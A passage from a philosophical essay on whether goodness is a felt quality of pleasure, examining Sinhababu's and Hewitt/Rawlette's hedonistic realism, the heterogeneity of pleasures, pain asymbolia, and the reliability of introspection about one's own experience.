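Sinhababu is better placed to answer this than they are. He can say that people learn by introspection that suffering is bad, but that nobody could learn by introspection that she has special duties to her children. But people hate suffering, and that alone would have led them to think it bad, so he needs some evidence that their belief comes from introspection.

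## Does the idea of goodness come from feeling good?

Rawlette ties the belief that suffering is bad more closely to the feeling than Sinhababu does. In her dissertation, which she wrote as Hewitt, she argues that people get the idea of badness from feeling bad. On her view, the burned cook got her standard of badness from feelings like the pain of her burn, rather than judging that pain by a standard she already had.

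Hewitt introduces the theory by answering R. M. Hare, who asked readers to compare a world with objective values to one from which they have vanished. People in both worlds care about the same things, and Hare thought nobody could name a difference between the worlds. Hewitt agrees that values unconnected to anything people feel would make no difference. But she replies that people's experiences are part of the world, so if value is a quality of experience, a world without it would be very different for the people in it. The cook, for example, might still feel heat in her palm without it feeling bad.

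### Goodness as a felt quality

Philosophers use "qualia" for felt qualities, such as the way red looks. Hewitt's normative qualia are goodness and badness, which she places on a single scale from extreme "ought-not-to-be-ness" to extreme "ought-to-be-ness". She finds the positive quality in pleasure, happiness, peacefulness and the feeling that life is meaningful, and remarks that peacefulness without it would be boredom. She finds the negative quality in pain, dislike, fear and despair. Whether such different experiences share a quality is a factual question, and she draws on pain research to support her view that they do.

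She holds that if they do, it is a conceptual truth that an experience with the positive quality is good, other things being equal. In her view, only experience is good in itself. A medicine or a kind act is good only because it leads to good experiences or prevents bad ones.

Philosophers who look for value in feelings often start with indignation or shame, because a person who feels them seems to perceive that some action is wrong. Hewitt starts with simpler feelings, which she says don't represent any value outside themselves. Her main evidence is that people can feel good or bad about nothing in particular, as when someone is just sad all morning. P. W. Nathan reported that electrical stimulation of parts of the temporal lobes can cause dread in a patient who can't explain what he dreads. The dread feels bad even though he has nothing in mind to call bad. An antirealist can accept this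 and say that the patient dislikes the dread itself, so the case shows only that an unpleasant feeling doesn't need an object.

Hewitt's claim that such feelings are objectively bad depends on her distinction between minds and judgments. She imagines two people who see a couple with many children. One approves of large families and feels good at the sight, while the other disapproves and feels bad. Their judgments determine how each of them feels, but nobody's judgment, including his own, can make the second person's bad feeling a good one. Sinhababu similarly takes "subjective" in the phrase "subjective experience" to mean internal to the mind, not dependent on attitudes.

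Many antirealists also say that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks. Simon Blackburn, for example, holds that people project their attitudes onto the world, but he says that kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Hewitt still counts him as an antirealist. On Blackburn's account, someone who says this is expressing another attitude, disapproval of people who would kick dogs if everyone else approved. Hewitt thinks the statement is true because the dog's pain is bad whether or not anyone disapproves of it.

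Street posed a dilemma for realists about pain. If a sensation can be a pain without the creature's disliking it, realists have to say that a sensation someone thoroughly enjoys may still be bad. But if a sensation is a pain only when the creature dislikes it, its badness seems to depend on the creature's attitude. Hewitt replies that the dislike is itself a feeling, and that this feeling is bad regardless of any further reaction to it. A penitent might welcome his pain, but Hewitt could say that he has a good feeling alongside the bad one, as she suggests masochists do. Her reply answers Street only if dislike is something people feel, and not just an inclination to make a sensation stop.

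### What a realist has to explain

Hewitt thinks that earlier realists never made it clear what goodness is or how anyone could find it. She ends her second chapter with four things that a plausible realism must provide:

1. An account of the concept of goodness, that is, of what people have in mind when they think of something as good.
2. An explanation of how things in the world objectively satisfy that concept.
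3. An explanation of how people can know which things satisfy it.
4. An explanation of why people are often mistaken about what is good.

Explaining the concept of goodness doesn't require defining it. Most people couldn't define "red", but they understand it because they can call the color to mind. Hewitt says the same about "good", and takes its basic content to be the quality that pleasures share. On this view, an experience is good in the basic sense by having that quality. An action can't have it, but can be good in a more complex, instrumental sense by helping to produce experiences that have it.

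Universal agreement about what to call good wouldn't be enough to meet Hewitt's second requirement. People might agree just because they have similar dispositions or upbringings, and she doesn't think that would make their judgments objectively true. Something in the concept itself has to make it apply to some things and not to others. She thinks a felt quality does this, because another experience either has the same quality or lacks it.

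People are directly aware of how their own experiences feel. They infer other people's pleasure and pain from behavior and circumstances, much as they infer that other people see colors. She says people make mistakes about value because they misjudge what their actions will lead to, want to believe that whatever benefits them is good, and call things good or bad because of feelings they merely associate with those things.

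Hewitt's explanations of knowledge and of error are hard to reconcile. If people are as directly aware of goodness as they are of red, it is surprising that so many intelligent people have failed to recognize it. Hewitt answers that the quality is so basic, and surrounded by so many associations, that finding it takes careful work. But noticing red takes no such work. The more reflection people need to recognize pleasure's goodness, the more easily that reflection could have been the source of the idea.

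### How a child might learn what "good" means

Crispin Wright doubted that anyone could get moral concepts from moral experience. He imagined a small child who becomes upset when she sees a jockey whipping a horse. She may only be afraid of the hooves or the jockey's mask. To disapprove of the whipping, she has to understand that the horse is suffering, and perhaps something about why the jockey is doing it. So she already needs the kind of concepts that the experience was supposed to give her.

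Hewitt accepts this about disapproval, but thinks Wright has picked too complicated a feeling. The child's fear is already bad, and she can feel it before she has any moral concepts. She gets a simple contrast between bad and good from fear, pain and contentment. As she learns to reason, she comes to think of some things as good for their effects, or as good for one person and bad for another. Eventually she can think of what is good all things considered, which for Hewitt means adding up the value of everyone's experiences.

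The obvious test would be to find someone who had never felt good or bad. Hewitt compares knowing these qualities to knowing color, which nobody can convey to a person blind from birth. But blind people learn to use color words quite well. They know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red is closer to orange than to blue. Someone who had never felt pleasure or pain might likewise learn what other people call good and what they do about it. Hewitt could reply that this person was using the word "good" without having the idea, so the person's fluency would not refute her.

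A whole community of people without positive or negative experiences would be a better test, because they would have nobody to copy. The 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things* discusses whether such people would never talk about goodness. If they still had goals, made agreements, and criticized those who broke them, they might well invent a word that they used much as English speakers use "good". Rawlette could insist that it meant something else, but she would need a reason besides her own theory. She doubts that people without these feelings could function normally, and points to Antonio Damasio's patients, whose difficulty in making decisions he attributed to impaired emotions. Patients who lost their feelings as adults wouldn't show whether the idea of goodness comes from feeling good, since they would have learned the word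 beforehand.

Carefully designed studies of young children might help. If children first used "good" for things that feel good, this would fit Hewitt's theory. But it would also fit the theories that the idea of goodness comes from wanting or from approval, because children also want those things and adults praise children with the same word. Better evidence for Hewitt would be children who called an experience good because it was pleasant, although they had no wish to continue it and had never heard anyone praise it. In her chapter on these concepts, Hewitt argues from reflection, not from studies of this kind.

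Even if children learn the word "good" from pleasure, goodness could be something else. People presumably learn what "heavy" means partly from the strain of lifting things. But a boulder that nobody has lifted is still heavy, and its heaviness isn't a feeling of strain. Hewitt therefore needs to show that the felt quality remains part of what "good" means, and not just that people learned the word from it.

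To support this, Hewitt imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. Once he has listed the colors, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, which Hewitt thinks he can describe only as "good" and "bad". But he could also write "pleasant" and "unpleasant", and Hewitt herself uses "pleasantness" as the nearest English word for the positive quality. If his word just describes a feeling, he has said nothing about value. If it also means that the feeling ought to exist, a critic can question whether he found that in the experience. Carlsmith makes much the same objection.

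*Book Review Notes* (2021), a blogger's notes on the later book, suggests that some readers may be "ought-to-be-ness-blind". These readers would notice that they found one feeling unbearable and another attractive, but not that either ought or ought not to exist. Rawlette could reply that they have the same feelings as everyone else but describe them incompletely. A reader who thinks nothing is missing from the scientist's list will still want to know what has been left out, and Rawlette can only ask that reader to look again.

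### Good actions and good chairs

Most things people call good are not feelings. Hewitt explains this largely by association. She cites Donald Hebb's 1949 theory that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire together. If something repeatedly makes a person feel good, seeing or imagining it can come to produce the good feeling directly. The person then takes the goodness of the feeling for a quality of the thing, as someone might think the green of his visual experience was in the grass.

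The same process can change what people like. Someone may find a food disgusting at first and enjoy it later, although its sweetness and texture haven't changed. Someone else may get sick after a meal and call the dish bad because he can no longer bear to eat it, even if it didn't cause his illness. Hewitt thinks many moral disagreements have a similar source, and that people often resolve them more easily by sharing each other's experiences than by arguing.

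Useful things can also come to seem good in themselves, a point Hewitt credits to Mill. A man who saves money for what it buys may eventually enjoy simply having it. By then he no longer thinks about its uses, and he may feel that the question of why money is good needs no answer. Hewitt would say that the man's enjoyment is intrinsically good but the money isn't.

Some uses of "good" need a different explanation. A good chair is good as a chair, and one can speak of a good criminal without approving of crime. Hewitt points out that we can ask why anyone should want a chair, and the answer will mention some further purpose. A pleasant taste is different because people can want it simply for being pleasant.

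Hewitt's theory can explain why people say that friendship, knowledge and courage are good. If they mean that these things lead to good experiences, they are often right. But many people mean that friendship is good in itself, and on her view they are wrong. This weakens her claim about what "good" means, because much of the evidence for a word's meaning is how people use it, and she has to explain away much of that use. It doesn't refute her theory, since a whole community can be mistaken about which things have a property.

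### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore argued that nobody could define "good" as "pleasant", or as anything else. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But a thoughtful person can wonder whether pleasant things are good. Moore concluded that the two words don't mean the same thing.

Allan Gibbard uses two imaginary philosophers to argue that "good" doesn't just mean "desired". Hedda thinks that only pleasure is good. Désiré thinks that "good" means "desired", and he says that other things besides pleasure are good. If he is right about the meaning of the word, he has said only that people desire other things besides pleasure, and Hedda can agree with that. Since the two of them do seem to disagree, his definition must leave something out.

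Moore later admitted that his supposed proofs were fallacious, and David Lewis pointed out that an analysis can be correct without being obvious. Hewitt nevertheless accepts that if goodness and pleasantness are conceptually linked as she claims, denying that pleasure is good must be incoherent. She gives two reasons why the denial may still sound coherent.

One explanation for why people deny that pleasure is always good is that they confuse intrinsic goodness with goodness all things considered. The pleasant taste of cough medicine is bad overall if it leads a child to drink the whole bottle. Someone who says that a pleasant taste isn't always good may be thinking of such cases. Even an ascetic who says that pleasure is always bad may mean that some other goal always outweighs it.

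Hewitt's other reason is that people mistake what they associate with pleasure for a property of pleasure. Someone whose pastor taught her that sensual pleasures are sinful may feel ashamed when she thinks about them. "Pleasure is bad" will then make sense to her, because thinking about pleasure makes her feel bad. Hewitt replies that the intrinsic value of a pleasure depends on how it feels to have it, not on how it feels to think about it.

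Hewitt thinks that anyone who attends only to how a cruel pleasure feels will see that the feeling is good. Suppose a boy humiliates a classmate and enjoys watching him cry. The situation is bad all things considered, since the classmate is suffering and the boy will probably do it again. Hewitt would also condemn the boy's disposition. She calls a torturer's similar disposition one of the worst a person can have, because it sets his interests against everyone else's. We also find it unpleasant to think about the boy's enjoyment, since we can hardly do so without thinking of the classmate. But all of this is separate from how the enjoyment feels to the boy, which may be just how other people feel when they are gardening.

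A critic could follow all of these steps, agreeing that the boy's enjoyment feels like a gardener's and ignoring its consequences, and still think it is bad to enjoy another person's tears. Hewitt replies that context is irrelevant to a pleasure's intrinsic properties. That is true if "intrinsic" covers only how an experience feels, but the critic's claim is that what a person enjoys can affect whether his enjoyment is good in itself. Hewitt has explained why someone might mistakenly believe this, but hasn't shown that it is a mistake.

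Hewitt also offers her own example, the claim that all pleasant experiences are intrinsically and unqualifiedly bad, which she expects readers to find incoherent. Many probably will find it at least very strange. But people can deny that pleasure is good without saying anything so extreme. Mackie's view implies that pleasure has no objective value, good or bad, and even people who are sure he is wrong can understand it.

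Gibbard explains the strangeness using Philippa Foot's example of a man who insists that clasping one's hands is good for its own sake. Gibbard says this man has crazy views about what to do but isn't confused about concepts. Someone who recommended pain for its own sake might be crazy in the same way. Hewitt replies that we wouldn't know what such a person meant by "good", unless he was just expressing approval. But the man who clasps his hands would baffle us just as much, and clasping one's hands has no part in the meaning of "good", so our bafflement doesn't show that someone has denied a conceptual truth.

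If Hewitt is right, people who deny that pleasure is even somewhat good are confused, but they may still be competent speakers. Competent speakers sometimes deny conceptual truths, just as a student who knows what the numbers mean can get a long calculation wrong. A teacher can show the student where he slipped, and Hewitt has to show where the philosophers who disagree with her went wrong. Her two explanations don't obviously cover them. Street, who was one of Hewitt's dissertation advisors, thinks pain's badness depends on attitudes. It is hard to believe that she thinks this because she confuses intrinsic and instrumental value, or because pain has pleasant associations for her.

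Hewitt agrees with Moore that nobody can define goodness in non-normative terms, but she says that the felt quality is already normative. She leaves open whether it is also natural, and so calls her position analytic descriptivism, the view that a description can give the meaning of "good". Rawlette (2016) kept this position, her reply to Moore and the same four requirements for realism in *The feeling of value*. The book's argument, as *Book Review Notes* traces it, goes through much the same stages as the dissertation's.

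### Is it like discovering that water is H2O?

Sinhababu also thinks that goodness is pleasure, but he treats this as something people discover, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, rather than something they could learn from the meaning of "good". People understood the word "water" for centuries before anyone knew what water was made of, and during that time it was an open question whether water was an element. So Moore's question could be open even if goodness is pleasure.

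This also gives Sinhababu a more natural account of people who disagree. For Hewitt, a person who denies that pleasure is at all good is saying something incoherent. Sinhababu can say that this person understands the word "good" but has a false belief, like someone in 1700 who thought that water was an element.

In 2008, Hewitt raised a difficulty for earlier naturalists who compared goodness with water. Chemists could find water by looking for a clear, tasteless liquid, and then analyze it. People similarly need a way to find goodness before they can discover what it is. Richard Boyd proposed that "good" refers to whatever natural properties regulate people's use of the word. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied by imagining Moral Twin Earth, a planet where people use "good" to guide their actions as we do, but where different properties regulate its use. If Boyd were right, an Earthling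 who said that satisfying some need was good and a Twin Earthling who denied it would be talking about different things. But they seem to have a real disagreement about what to do.

David Brink considered avoiding this problem by saying that the word refers to whatever people would apply it to after full reflection. The inhabitants of the two planets might then mean the same thing by it. Hewitt answers that people need some idea of goodness to guide their reflection, and that a realist should be explaining that idea.

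Sinhababu isn't committed to Boyd's theory, and he can say that people find goodness by introspecting on their pleasures. But they have to recognize it as goodness. Hewitt can explain how they recognize it, because she thinks they got the idea of goodness from the same feeling. If Sinhababu accepts her explanation, he has to answer Moore too. Otherwise he needs another account of what people are looking for. He may have one in a premise of his 2023 essay, which says that something is good if and only if it should please all metaphysically possible moral perceivers.

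He would still have less evidence than the chemists had. They could split water with an electric current, collecting two volumes of hydrogen for every volume of oxygen, and they could burn the hydrogen to get water back. They did this with samples that everyone already agreed were water. Nobody has a collection of things that everyone agrees are good in themselves, so he could not check whether they are all pleasures.

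## Is there a single feeling of goodness, and can people detect it accurately?

Sinhababu and Hewitt both suppose that pleasures have a felt quality in common. If the pleasures of a hot bath and a friend's success don't feel alike in any way, people could not have drawn the idea of goodness from a single quality, and they cannot recognize one in both through introspection. Fred Feldman doubts that there is such a quality. He compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing on a quiet beach with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day, and finds them not at all alike. Korsgaard similarly asks what nausea shares with a migraine or a pinprick, if painfulness lies in how they feel. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem.

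### Feeling good or being wanted

One solution is to look for the common element in people's attitudes. *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (Bramble, 2013) argues against attitude theories, most of which now resemble Chris Heathwood's. On his theory, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it to be occurring at that moment, for its own sake, and unpleasant if she wants it not to be occurring. The sunbather and the beer drinker may then have nothing in common except that each wants what he is feeling.

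If Heathwood is right, the introspective argument faces a serious problem. Someone paying attention to how a warm bath feels would notice warmth and perhaps heavy limbs. They might also notice that they want the warmth to continue, but that is different from noticing that the warmth is good.

However, attitude theories seem to get the order of events wrong. The smell of jasmine can seem pleasant to someone walking past before she has had time to want anything. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, calls the motivational theory "backwards", and people plausibly want such experiences because they feel good.

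Attitude theorists also have to say whether wanting feels like anything. If it needn't, one person could be in agony and another in bliss while their experiences felt exactly the same, just because only the first wanted hers to stop, which is hard to believe. If wanting always has a feel, attitude theorists have included a feeling in pleasure after all, and they have to say whether that feeling is the same in every case.

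Philosophers who think pleasures feel alike mostly explain the likeness by analogy. Sinhababu points out that looking at a lemon and looking at a sunny sky are very different experiences, but both are bright. He thinks hedonic tone is similarly thin and usually mixed with other feelings such as warmth or pressure. Roger Crisp compares pleasures to colors. Red isn't bluish, but seeing red and seeing blue are both experiences of color. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness, which is a dimension along which people can rank a symphony, falling rain and a bird's song, rather than a kind of sound.

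Bramble thinks the last two analogies fail. He says that experiences of red and blue are alike in being visual, whereas pleasures can come through any of the senses or through the emotions. He also argues, against Kagan, that pleasantness can drop to nothing without the experience ending. Someone who gets bored in the park may lose all her pleasure in sitting there and still have the experience of sitting there, whereas if she turns the volume of a tune down to nothing, she no longer hears it.

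This objection may show only that loudness is a bad example. A photograph can lose all its color and still be recognizable. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. On this view, an experience in the middle would be neutral, and there is no reason for it to disappear.

Bramble believes in a distinct pleasant feeling that permeates an experience in tiny amounts. On his view, if one listener enjoys Bach and another doesn't, the first has this feeling scattered through her experience. Each bit is too faint to notice easily, and the bits form different patterns in different pleasures, so it isn't surprising that Feldman can't find what sunbathing and beer have in common. Bramble suggests that an orgasm gives a better idea of the pleasant feeling, and a stubbed toe of the unpleasant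 one, because each delivers a large amount at once.

Sinhababu can't easily use Bramble's defense of the common feeling, which supposes that people are bad at noticing it. Sinhababu needs people to notice the feeling and recognize that it is good. If it is nearly imperceptible in most pleasures, introspection might show people only that a few intense pleasures are good, and they would have to infer that the rest are too.

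Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic tone and the heterogeneity of pleasure*, argues that neither introspection nor science provides clear evidence against a quality shared by all pleasures. He adds that if there isn't one, we should conclude that there are several hedonic tones, and not that pleasure is a matter of liking or wanting. Sinhababu offers readers who agree with Feldman a similar option, a version of hedonism in which each fundamental kind of pleasure has its own kind of goodness.

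The fallback, that there are several kinds of goodness, makes pleasures hard to compare. Suppose that sunbathing has one kind of goodness and beer another, and a man has time for only one. He may know by introspection that each is good in its own way, but not which is better. Utilitarians face the same problem when they try to add up everyone's pleasure. Any rule for trading one kind of goodness against another would be a further claim about value, and Sinhababu would need a reliable way to know it. He would also have to explain why several different feelings all count as goodness, if not because they feel alike in some way. And he would have to admit that he was wrong on a basic point when he introspected and found only one kind.

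People can compare very different pleasures, which Hewitt takes as evidence of a common quality. She cites experiments by Michel Cabanac and his colleagues in which subjects rated how pleasant or unpleasant they found combinations of two things, such as sweetness and sourness, or cold and fatigue. In other sessions the subjects could adjust one of the two, and they tended to choose the combinations with the highest total rating. In later experiments, people weighed the discomfort of cold against the fun of a video game, or physical pain against money. For example, if a player rates the game at +4 and the cold at −6, the total is −2, and the prediction is that he will give up the game to get warm.

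These results fit both the theory of a common feeling and Heathwood's theory. If the player's ratings reflect how strongly he wants each experience to continue or stop, the same totals will predict what he does. People can also put a price on a holiday and a dental crown without supposing the two feel alike.

The evidence from neuroscience is similarly inconclusive. Hewitt draws on a review by Jaak Panksepp, who found that grief and loneliness share some of the neural pathways that make pain hurt. The opiates that stop people minding their pain also relieve signs of distress in many animals separated from their companions. Weak stimulation of the periaqueductal gray, a part of the brain stem that helps control pain, readily causes emotional distress. Hewitt suggests that pain and grief share a feeling of badness. But they might instead share a mechanism that makes an animal want its situation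 to end, and a brain area's involvement in both wouldn't show whether it produced the feeling or the desire.

### Pain that people don't mind

People sometimes feel pain without it feeling bad. Those who take morphine or oxycodone often say that the drug makes them stop caring about their pain more than it removes it. Patients have reported similar experiences after prefrontal lobotomies or lesions of the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to a brain region called the insula, people recognize a pinprick as painful but don't pull away, and some of them smile or laugh.

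Hewitt thinks these people still have the sensations that bodily damage causes, but have lost the feeling of badness that normally comes with them.

Richard Hall draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. He argues that the patients' experience can feel the same as before and that they have stopped disliking it, so unpleasantness is an attitude rather than a feeling. He suggests that people come to dislike pain sensations because they associate them with the distress they feel at seeing their bodies damaged. Hewitt replies that Hall gives no reason to think this distress isn't itself a feeling.

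The patients' reports can't settle the disagreement. Both sides agree that a man who says "it still hurts, but I don't mind" has lost something, and his words fit either account of what he lost. Asking him whether his experience has changed or only what he wants might help, but his comparison would be hard to trust, because morphine makes people calm and drowsy and a lobotomy has much wider effects.

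Korsgaard says that pain is less horrible if you take a tranquilizer or lie down, although the sensations don't change, and she infers that painfulness consists in the urge to fight them. Hewitt can reply that lying down may weaken the feeling of badness without changing the throbbing in a person's leg.

Street argues that a realist must say either that pain is bad even when someone enjoys it or that it is bad only because someone dislikes it. This dilemma works best against a realist who thinks of pain as a single sensation. Hewitt can agree with Street that a stabbing or burning sensation isn't bad in itself, because she thinks the bad part is a second feeling, the dislike.

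Street could also ask whether someone could have this second feeling and enjoy it. Hewitt says that its badness doesn't depend on any reaction to it, so she has to answer that it would still be bad. This is easier to accept than the same claim about a stabbing sensation, since the person would still be feeling something awful, even if he also felt pleasure. But if nothing could count as that feeling unless the person having it was against it, Street could say that its badness depends on an attitude after all.

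Austen Clark denies that there is a second feeling. He agrees that pain has a sensory character and is also undesirable, but he thinks the undesirability is a matter of motivation. Two people might have exactly the same sensation, but only one might find it painful because their preferences differ. Clark thinks we can't define a felt quality by what it makes people do, but that we can define aversion that way. So he concludes that painfulness isn't a felt quality.

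Clark's example shows that painfulness isn't part of the sensation the two people share, but not that they feel the same overall. Hewitt objects that Clark hasn't considered whether aversion has a feel of its own, which might be present in only one of the two people.

### Feelings and behavior

As Hewitt admits, nobody can prove that a feeling exists by pointing at it. She therefore looks for cases in which people feel one way and behave another. She imagines a woman who smiles and asks for more when someone pricks her with a pin, although she desperately wants it to stop and can't make her body show it. A less extreme case occurred when C. W. Sem-Jacobsen stimulated patients' brains through implanted electrodes. One patient smiled and laughed whenever he stimulated a site that researchers thought was a strong pleasure region. Then one day she became angry and told him she was fed up and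 didn't enjoy it at all.

Spinal reflexes show the opposite. After a person's spinal cord is severed, her leg may pull away from something harmful although she reports no pain. If an experimenter also stimulates other parts of her body, the movement can adjust so well that she seems to have chosen the best way to escape.

These cases show that feeling averse to something isn't the same as moving away from it, but an attitude theorist can agree. He can say that the patient who smiled wanted the stimulation to stop, and that the person with the spinal injury has no attitude toward what is happening to her leg. The first patient may also have enjoyed the early sessions and later tired of them.

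Hewitt then considers whether aversion might be a tendency to plan an escape. She imagines a paralyzed man who can't form any plan because he doesn't understand cause and effect, and she thinks he could still feel how bad pain is. Newborn babies can't plan either, but most people believe that they suffer. This is a good argument against identifying aversion with planning. But Heathwood can say that a baby wants the pain gone without knowing how to get rid of it. To refute him, Hewitt would need someone who felt the badness of a pain and had no wish at all for it to stop, and few people could say with confidence what that person was feeling.

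Another possible explanation, suggested by William James's theory of emotion, is that what seems to be a feeling of badness is just an awareness of clenched teeth, tense muscles and other bodily changes. Against this, Hewitt cites a 1962 experiment in which Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline. The injection changed their mood only when their situation was at least slightly cheerful or slightly irritating, and people in the same situations who got an inactive injection showed no such change. So arousal alone didn't determine whether they felt good or bad. Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Even if the experiment is sound, an attitude theorist can say that the situation affected people's mood by giving them something to like or dislike.

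Hewitt also has a more general reason to expect a feeling of badness, which is that people usually experience the information they use in conscious decisions. Patients with blindsight, who have lost visual experience through brain damage, may be able to walk around furniture they can't describe. One such patient could tell a circle from a cross, and said he did it by sensations of "smoothness" and "jaggedness". Hewitt argues that someone who sees a lion can't think about how to escape unless she is also conscious that the lion is bad for her, so her brain would need some way of making her feel this.

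The feeling might still be arbitrary. If red and yellow swapped places in everyone's experience, people could still recognize bananas. Hewitt doubts that pleasant and unpleasant feelings could swap as harmlessly, because people who felt good about everything they needed to avoid would probably behave differently. She offers this as an intuition, not a scientific account.

In 1961, J. N. Findlay used a similar intuition against the view that pleasure is a felt quality. He argued that if pleasure were a quality like sweetness, it would be an accident that people wanted it, which he thought absurd. Bramble prefers Irwin Goldstein's reply that people seek pleasure because they recognize that it is good. This reply can't be independent evidence for hedonism, since someone who doubts that pleasure is good will doubt that people recognize it as good. It is also hard to apply to animals, which seek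 pleasure but, as far as anyone knows, have no beliefs about value.

### Mistakes about one's own experience

Even if there is a common feeling of goodness, people still have to be able to detect it. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people are bad at judging their own experience, even when they reflect calmly on what they are currently feeling. In one of his examples, his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none. But he thinks she is right, as she usually is, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

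He finds similar mistakes about vision. Most people he asks say they experience a fairly large part of their desk clearly at any moment. He recommends a test that Daniel Dennett devised. You keep your eyes on a point in front of you, hold a playing card at arm's length just out of view, and slowly bring it toward the center. People are surprised at how close it has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen. Eyesight is sharp only within an area of about one or two degrees, roughly the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

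The card shows that people overestimate what they can see, which isn't quite the same as being wrong about their experience. Schwitzgebel therefore has them attend to the parts of a scene they aren't looking at. Most come to think their experience there is much hazier than they had said. If they have changed their minds about the same experience, they were wrong either before or after.

In 2002, professional philosophers at a week-long seminar in Santa Cruz discussed whether thinking has a distinctive feel, apart from the images and emotions that accompany it. At the end, 17 said that it does and 8 said that it doesn't. Unless their minds differ in this respect, at least 8 of the 25 were wrong about their own experience of thinking.

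The dispute about hedonic tone looks much the same. Crisp finds a common quality in his pleasures, while Feldman finds almost nothing in common among his. Schwitzgebel asks whether joy has a single recognizable core or is sometimes a thrill and sometimes a feeling of expansiveness, and he doubts that most people can easily answer.

Disagreement about whether pleasures feel alike is a problem for Sinhababu, who uses disagreement to argue that moral intuition is unreliable. By the same standard, it is a reason to distrust introspection on that question. He replies that Schwitzgebel's examples usually don't involve introspection, because people can form false beliefs about their experience by reasoning about what it is likely to be. For example, someone may think her whole desk must look clear to her because each part is clear when she looks at that part.

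That is probably what happens in some of the cases. But Schwitzgebel uses "introspection" to mean whatever method people normally use to judge their experience. If people normally let their expectations influence what they say about their experience, reserving the word for the times when they don't doesn't make them more accurate. Sinhababu would also have to show that the belief in pleasure's goodness comes from introspection in his narrower sense, since most people expect pleasure to be good before they examine any particular pleasure.

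Haybron (2007), in *Do we know how happy we are?*, argues that serious mistakes about one's own feelings may be widespread, and that a mood can greatly affect a person's experience even when she can't discern it. In a book published the next year, he observes that tense people often learn that they are tense only when they get a massage. He also describes a man whose refrigerator has whined for so long that he no longer notices it. When the compressor stops, the man notices the silence, then a headache, and realizes how unpleasant the noise had been. Haybron thinks the man might have missed this even if he had asked himself whether he was enjoying the afternoon.

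Bramble uses the refrigerator example against attitude theories. He argues that a man who is unaware of an experience can't want it to stop, so if the experience was unpleasant all along, its unpleasantness can't have depended on what he wanted. In *Reflective Blindness, Depression and Unpleasant Experiences*, Ventham defends the desire account against such examples, looking especially at people with depression. Bramble's argument is also a problem for hedonists who rely on introspection, because if people often suffer without noticing it, they can learn less about the value of their experiences by attending to how they feel.

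The example isn't decisive. Perhaps the man had stopped experiencing the noise, and the silence felt wonderful because it was a change. The headache suggests the noise had been affecting him, but a noise he didn't experience might cause a headache too. Haybron also describes Glen, a mechanic from Detroit, who revisits the countryside where he grew up and realizes how unhappy he has been in the city. But Glen is judging his life in Detroit from memory, which may be a worse guide to what he felt there than introspection was at the time.

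Some researchers deny that emotions can be unconscious. *Affective Ignorance* (2009) quotes several of them, including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who wrote in 1994 that "Nonconscious emotions do not exist." Haybron could accept this, because a person can have a conscious feeling without noticing it. *The experience and meta awareness of pleasure* illustrates the difference with an experiment in which readers had to watch for moments when their minds wandered. An experimenter also asked them from time to time whether they were zoning out, and on more than 11% of these occasions they were. They recognized the lapse once asked, so their failure was milder than the one Haybron describes.

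Several philosophers think the case against introspection is overstated. Rik Peels argues that experiments critics have cited, such as those in which people fail to notice large changes in a scene, either don't concern introspective beliefs or don't show that introspection is unreliable. Windt, in *Introspective Insecurity*, argues that Schwitzgebel establishes less than he claims, and that some kinds of experience are more elusive than others. That difference would help Sinhababu's case if pleasure and pain were among the less elusive kinds.

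### Knowing that it hurts

People do seem able to detect serious pain accurately. Sinhababu points out that even Schwitzgebel allows that people can know by introspection whether they are in serious pain. He infers that they should also be able to tell what pain is like. Schwitzgebel agrees that it is hard to go badly wrong about a really vivid pain, but he says that relying only on such examples "rigs the game". People confuse mild pains with itches and tingles, and a football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt. Schwitzgebel even wonders whether some people with psychosomatic pain falsely believe they are in pain.

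The cook who has burned her hand can know that she is in pain without knowing exactly how bad it is. Haybron thinks that a vague malaise can spoil a person's experience far more than the sharper ache of a stubbed toe, although she is more likely to notice the ache. If that is right, someone could be quite reliable at detecting her pains and still misjudge which of her bad experiences is worst. Hedonists need these judgments to be accurate too, because they want to compare experiences as well as say which are good or bad.

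Sinhababu says that when pain comes on suddenly, he can come to believe that his experience has become worse. People may well be good at noticing such sudden changes. Deciding whether an hour of mild anxiety is worse than a few seconds of sharp pain is much harder, and having felt both doesn't guarantee the right answer.

The cook may know even less about what her pain is. Clark, Hall and Hewitt have presumably all been in serious pain and known it, but they disagree about whether painfulness is a felt quality. Similarly, people can recognize water by sight without seeing what it is made of. So Sinhababu's inference holds only if knowing "what pain is like" requires very little. The cook knows that her burn feels awful, and attitude theorists will agree if this means that she badly wants the pain to stop. But to know that the experience contains a quality of badness, she needs more than the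 knowledge that Schwitzgebel grants her.

De Vlieger and Giustina argue in *Introspection of Emotions* that people come to know their emotions in stages. In the most basic stage, which may be very reliable, a person is aware of how an emotion feels without classifying it. Schwitzgebel at the sink might have been aware of his irritation in this way and then failed to recognize it as anger. But someone who believes that her pleasure is good has already classified it, so the reliability of the basic stage may not make her belief any safer.

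Defenders of direct acquaintance may say that mistakes are impossible here, because an experience can't differ from the way it appears. Schwitzgebel replies that "appears" has two meanings. Someone who says that the Democrats appear to be heading for defeat is giving a cautious opinion. If she says that one line in an optical illusion appears longer, she is describing her experience, since she may know that the lines are equal. In the first sense, her experience can appear to her to have a quality it lacks. For example, she might read that a drawing contains an illusion and wrongly conclude that one line looks longer to her.

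### Illusionism

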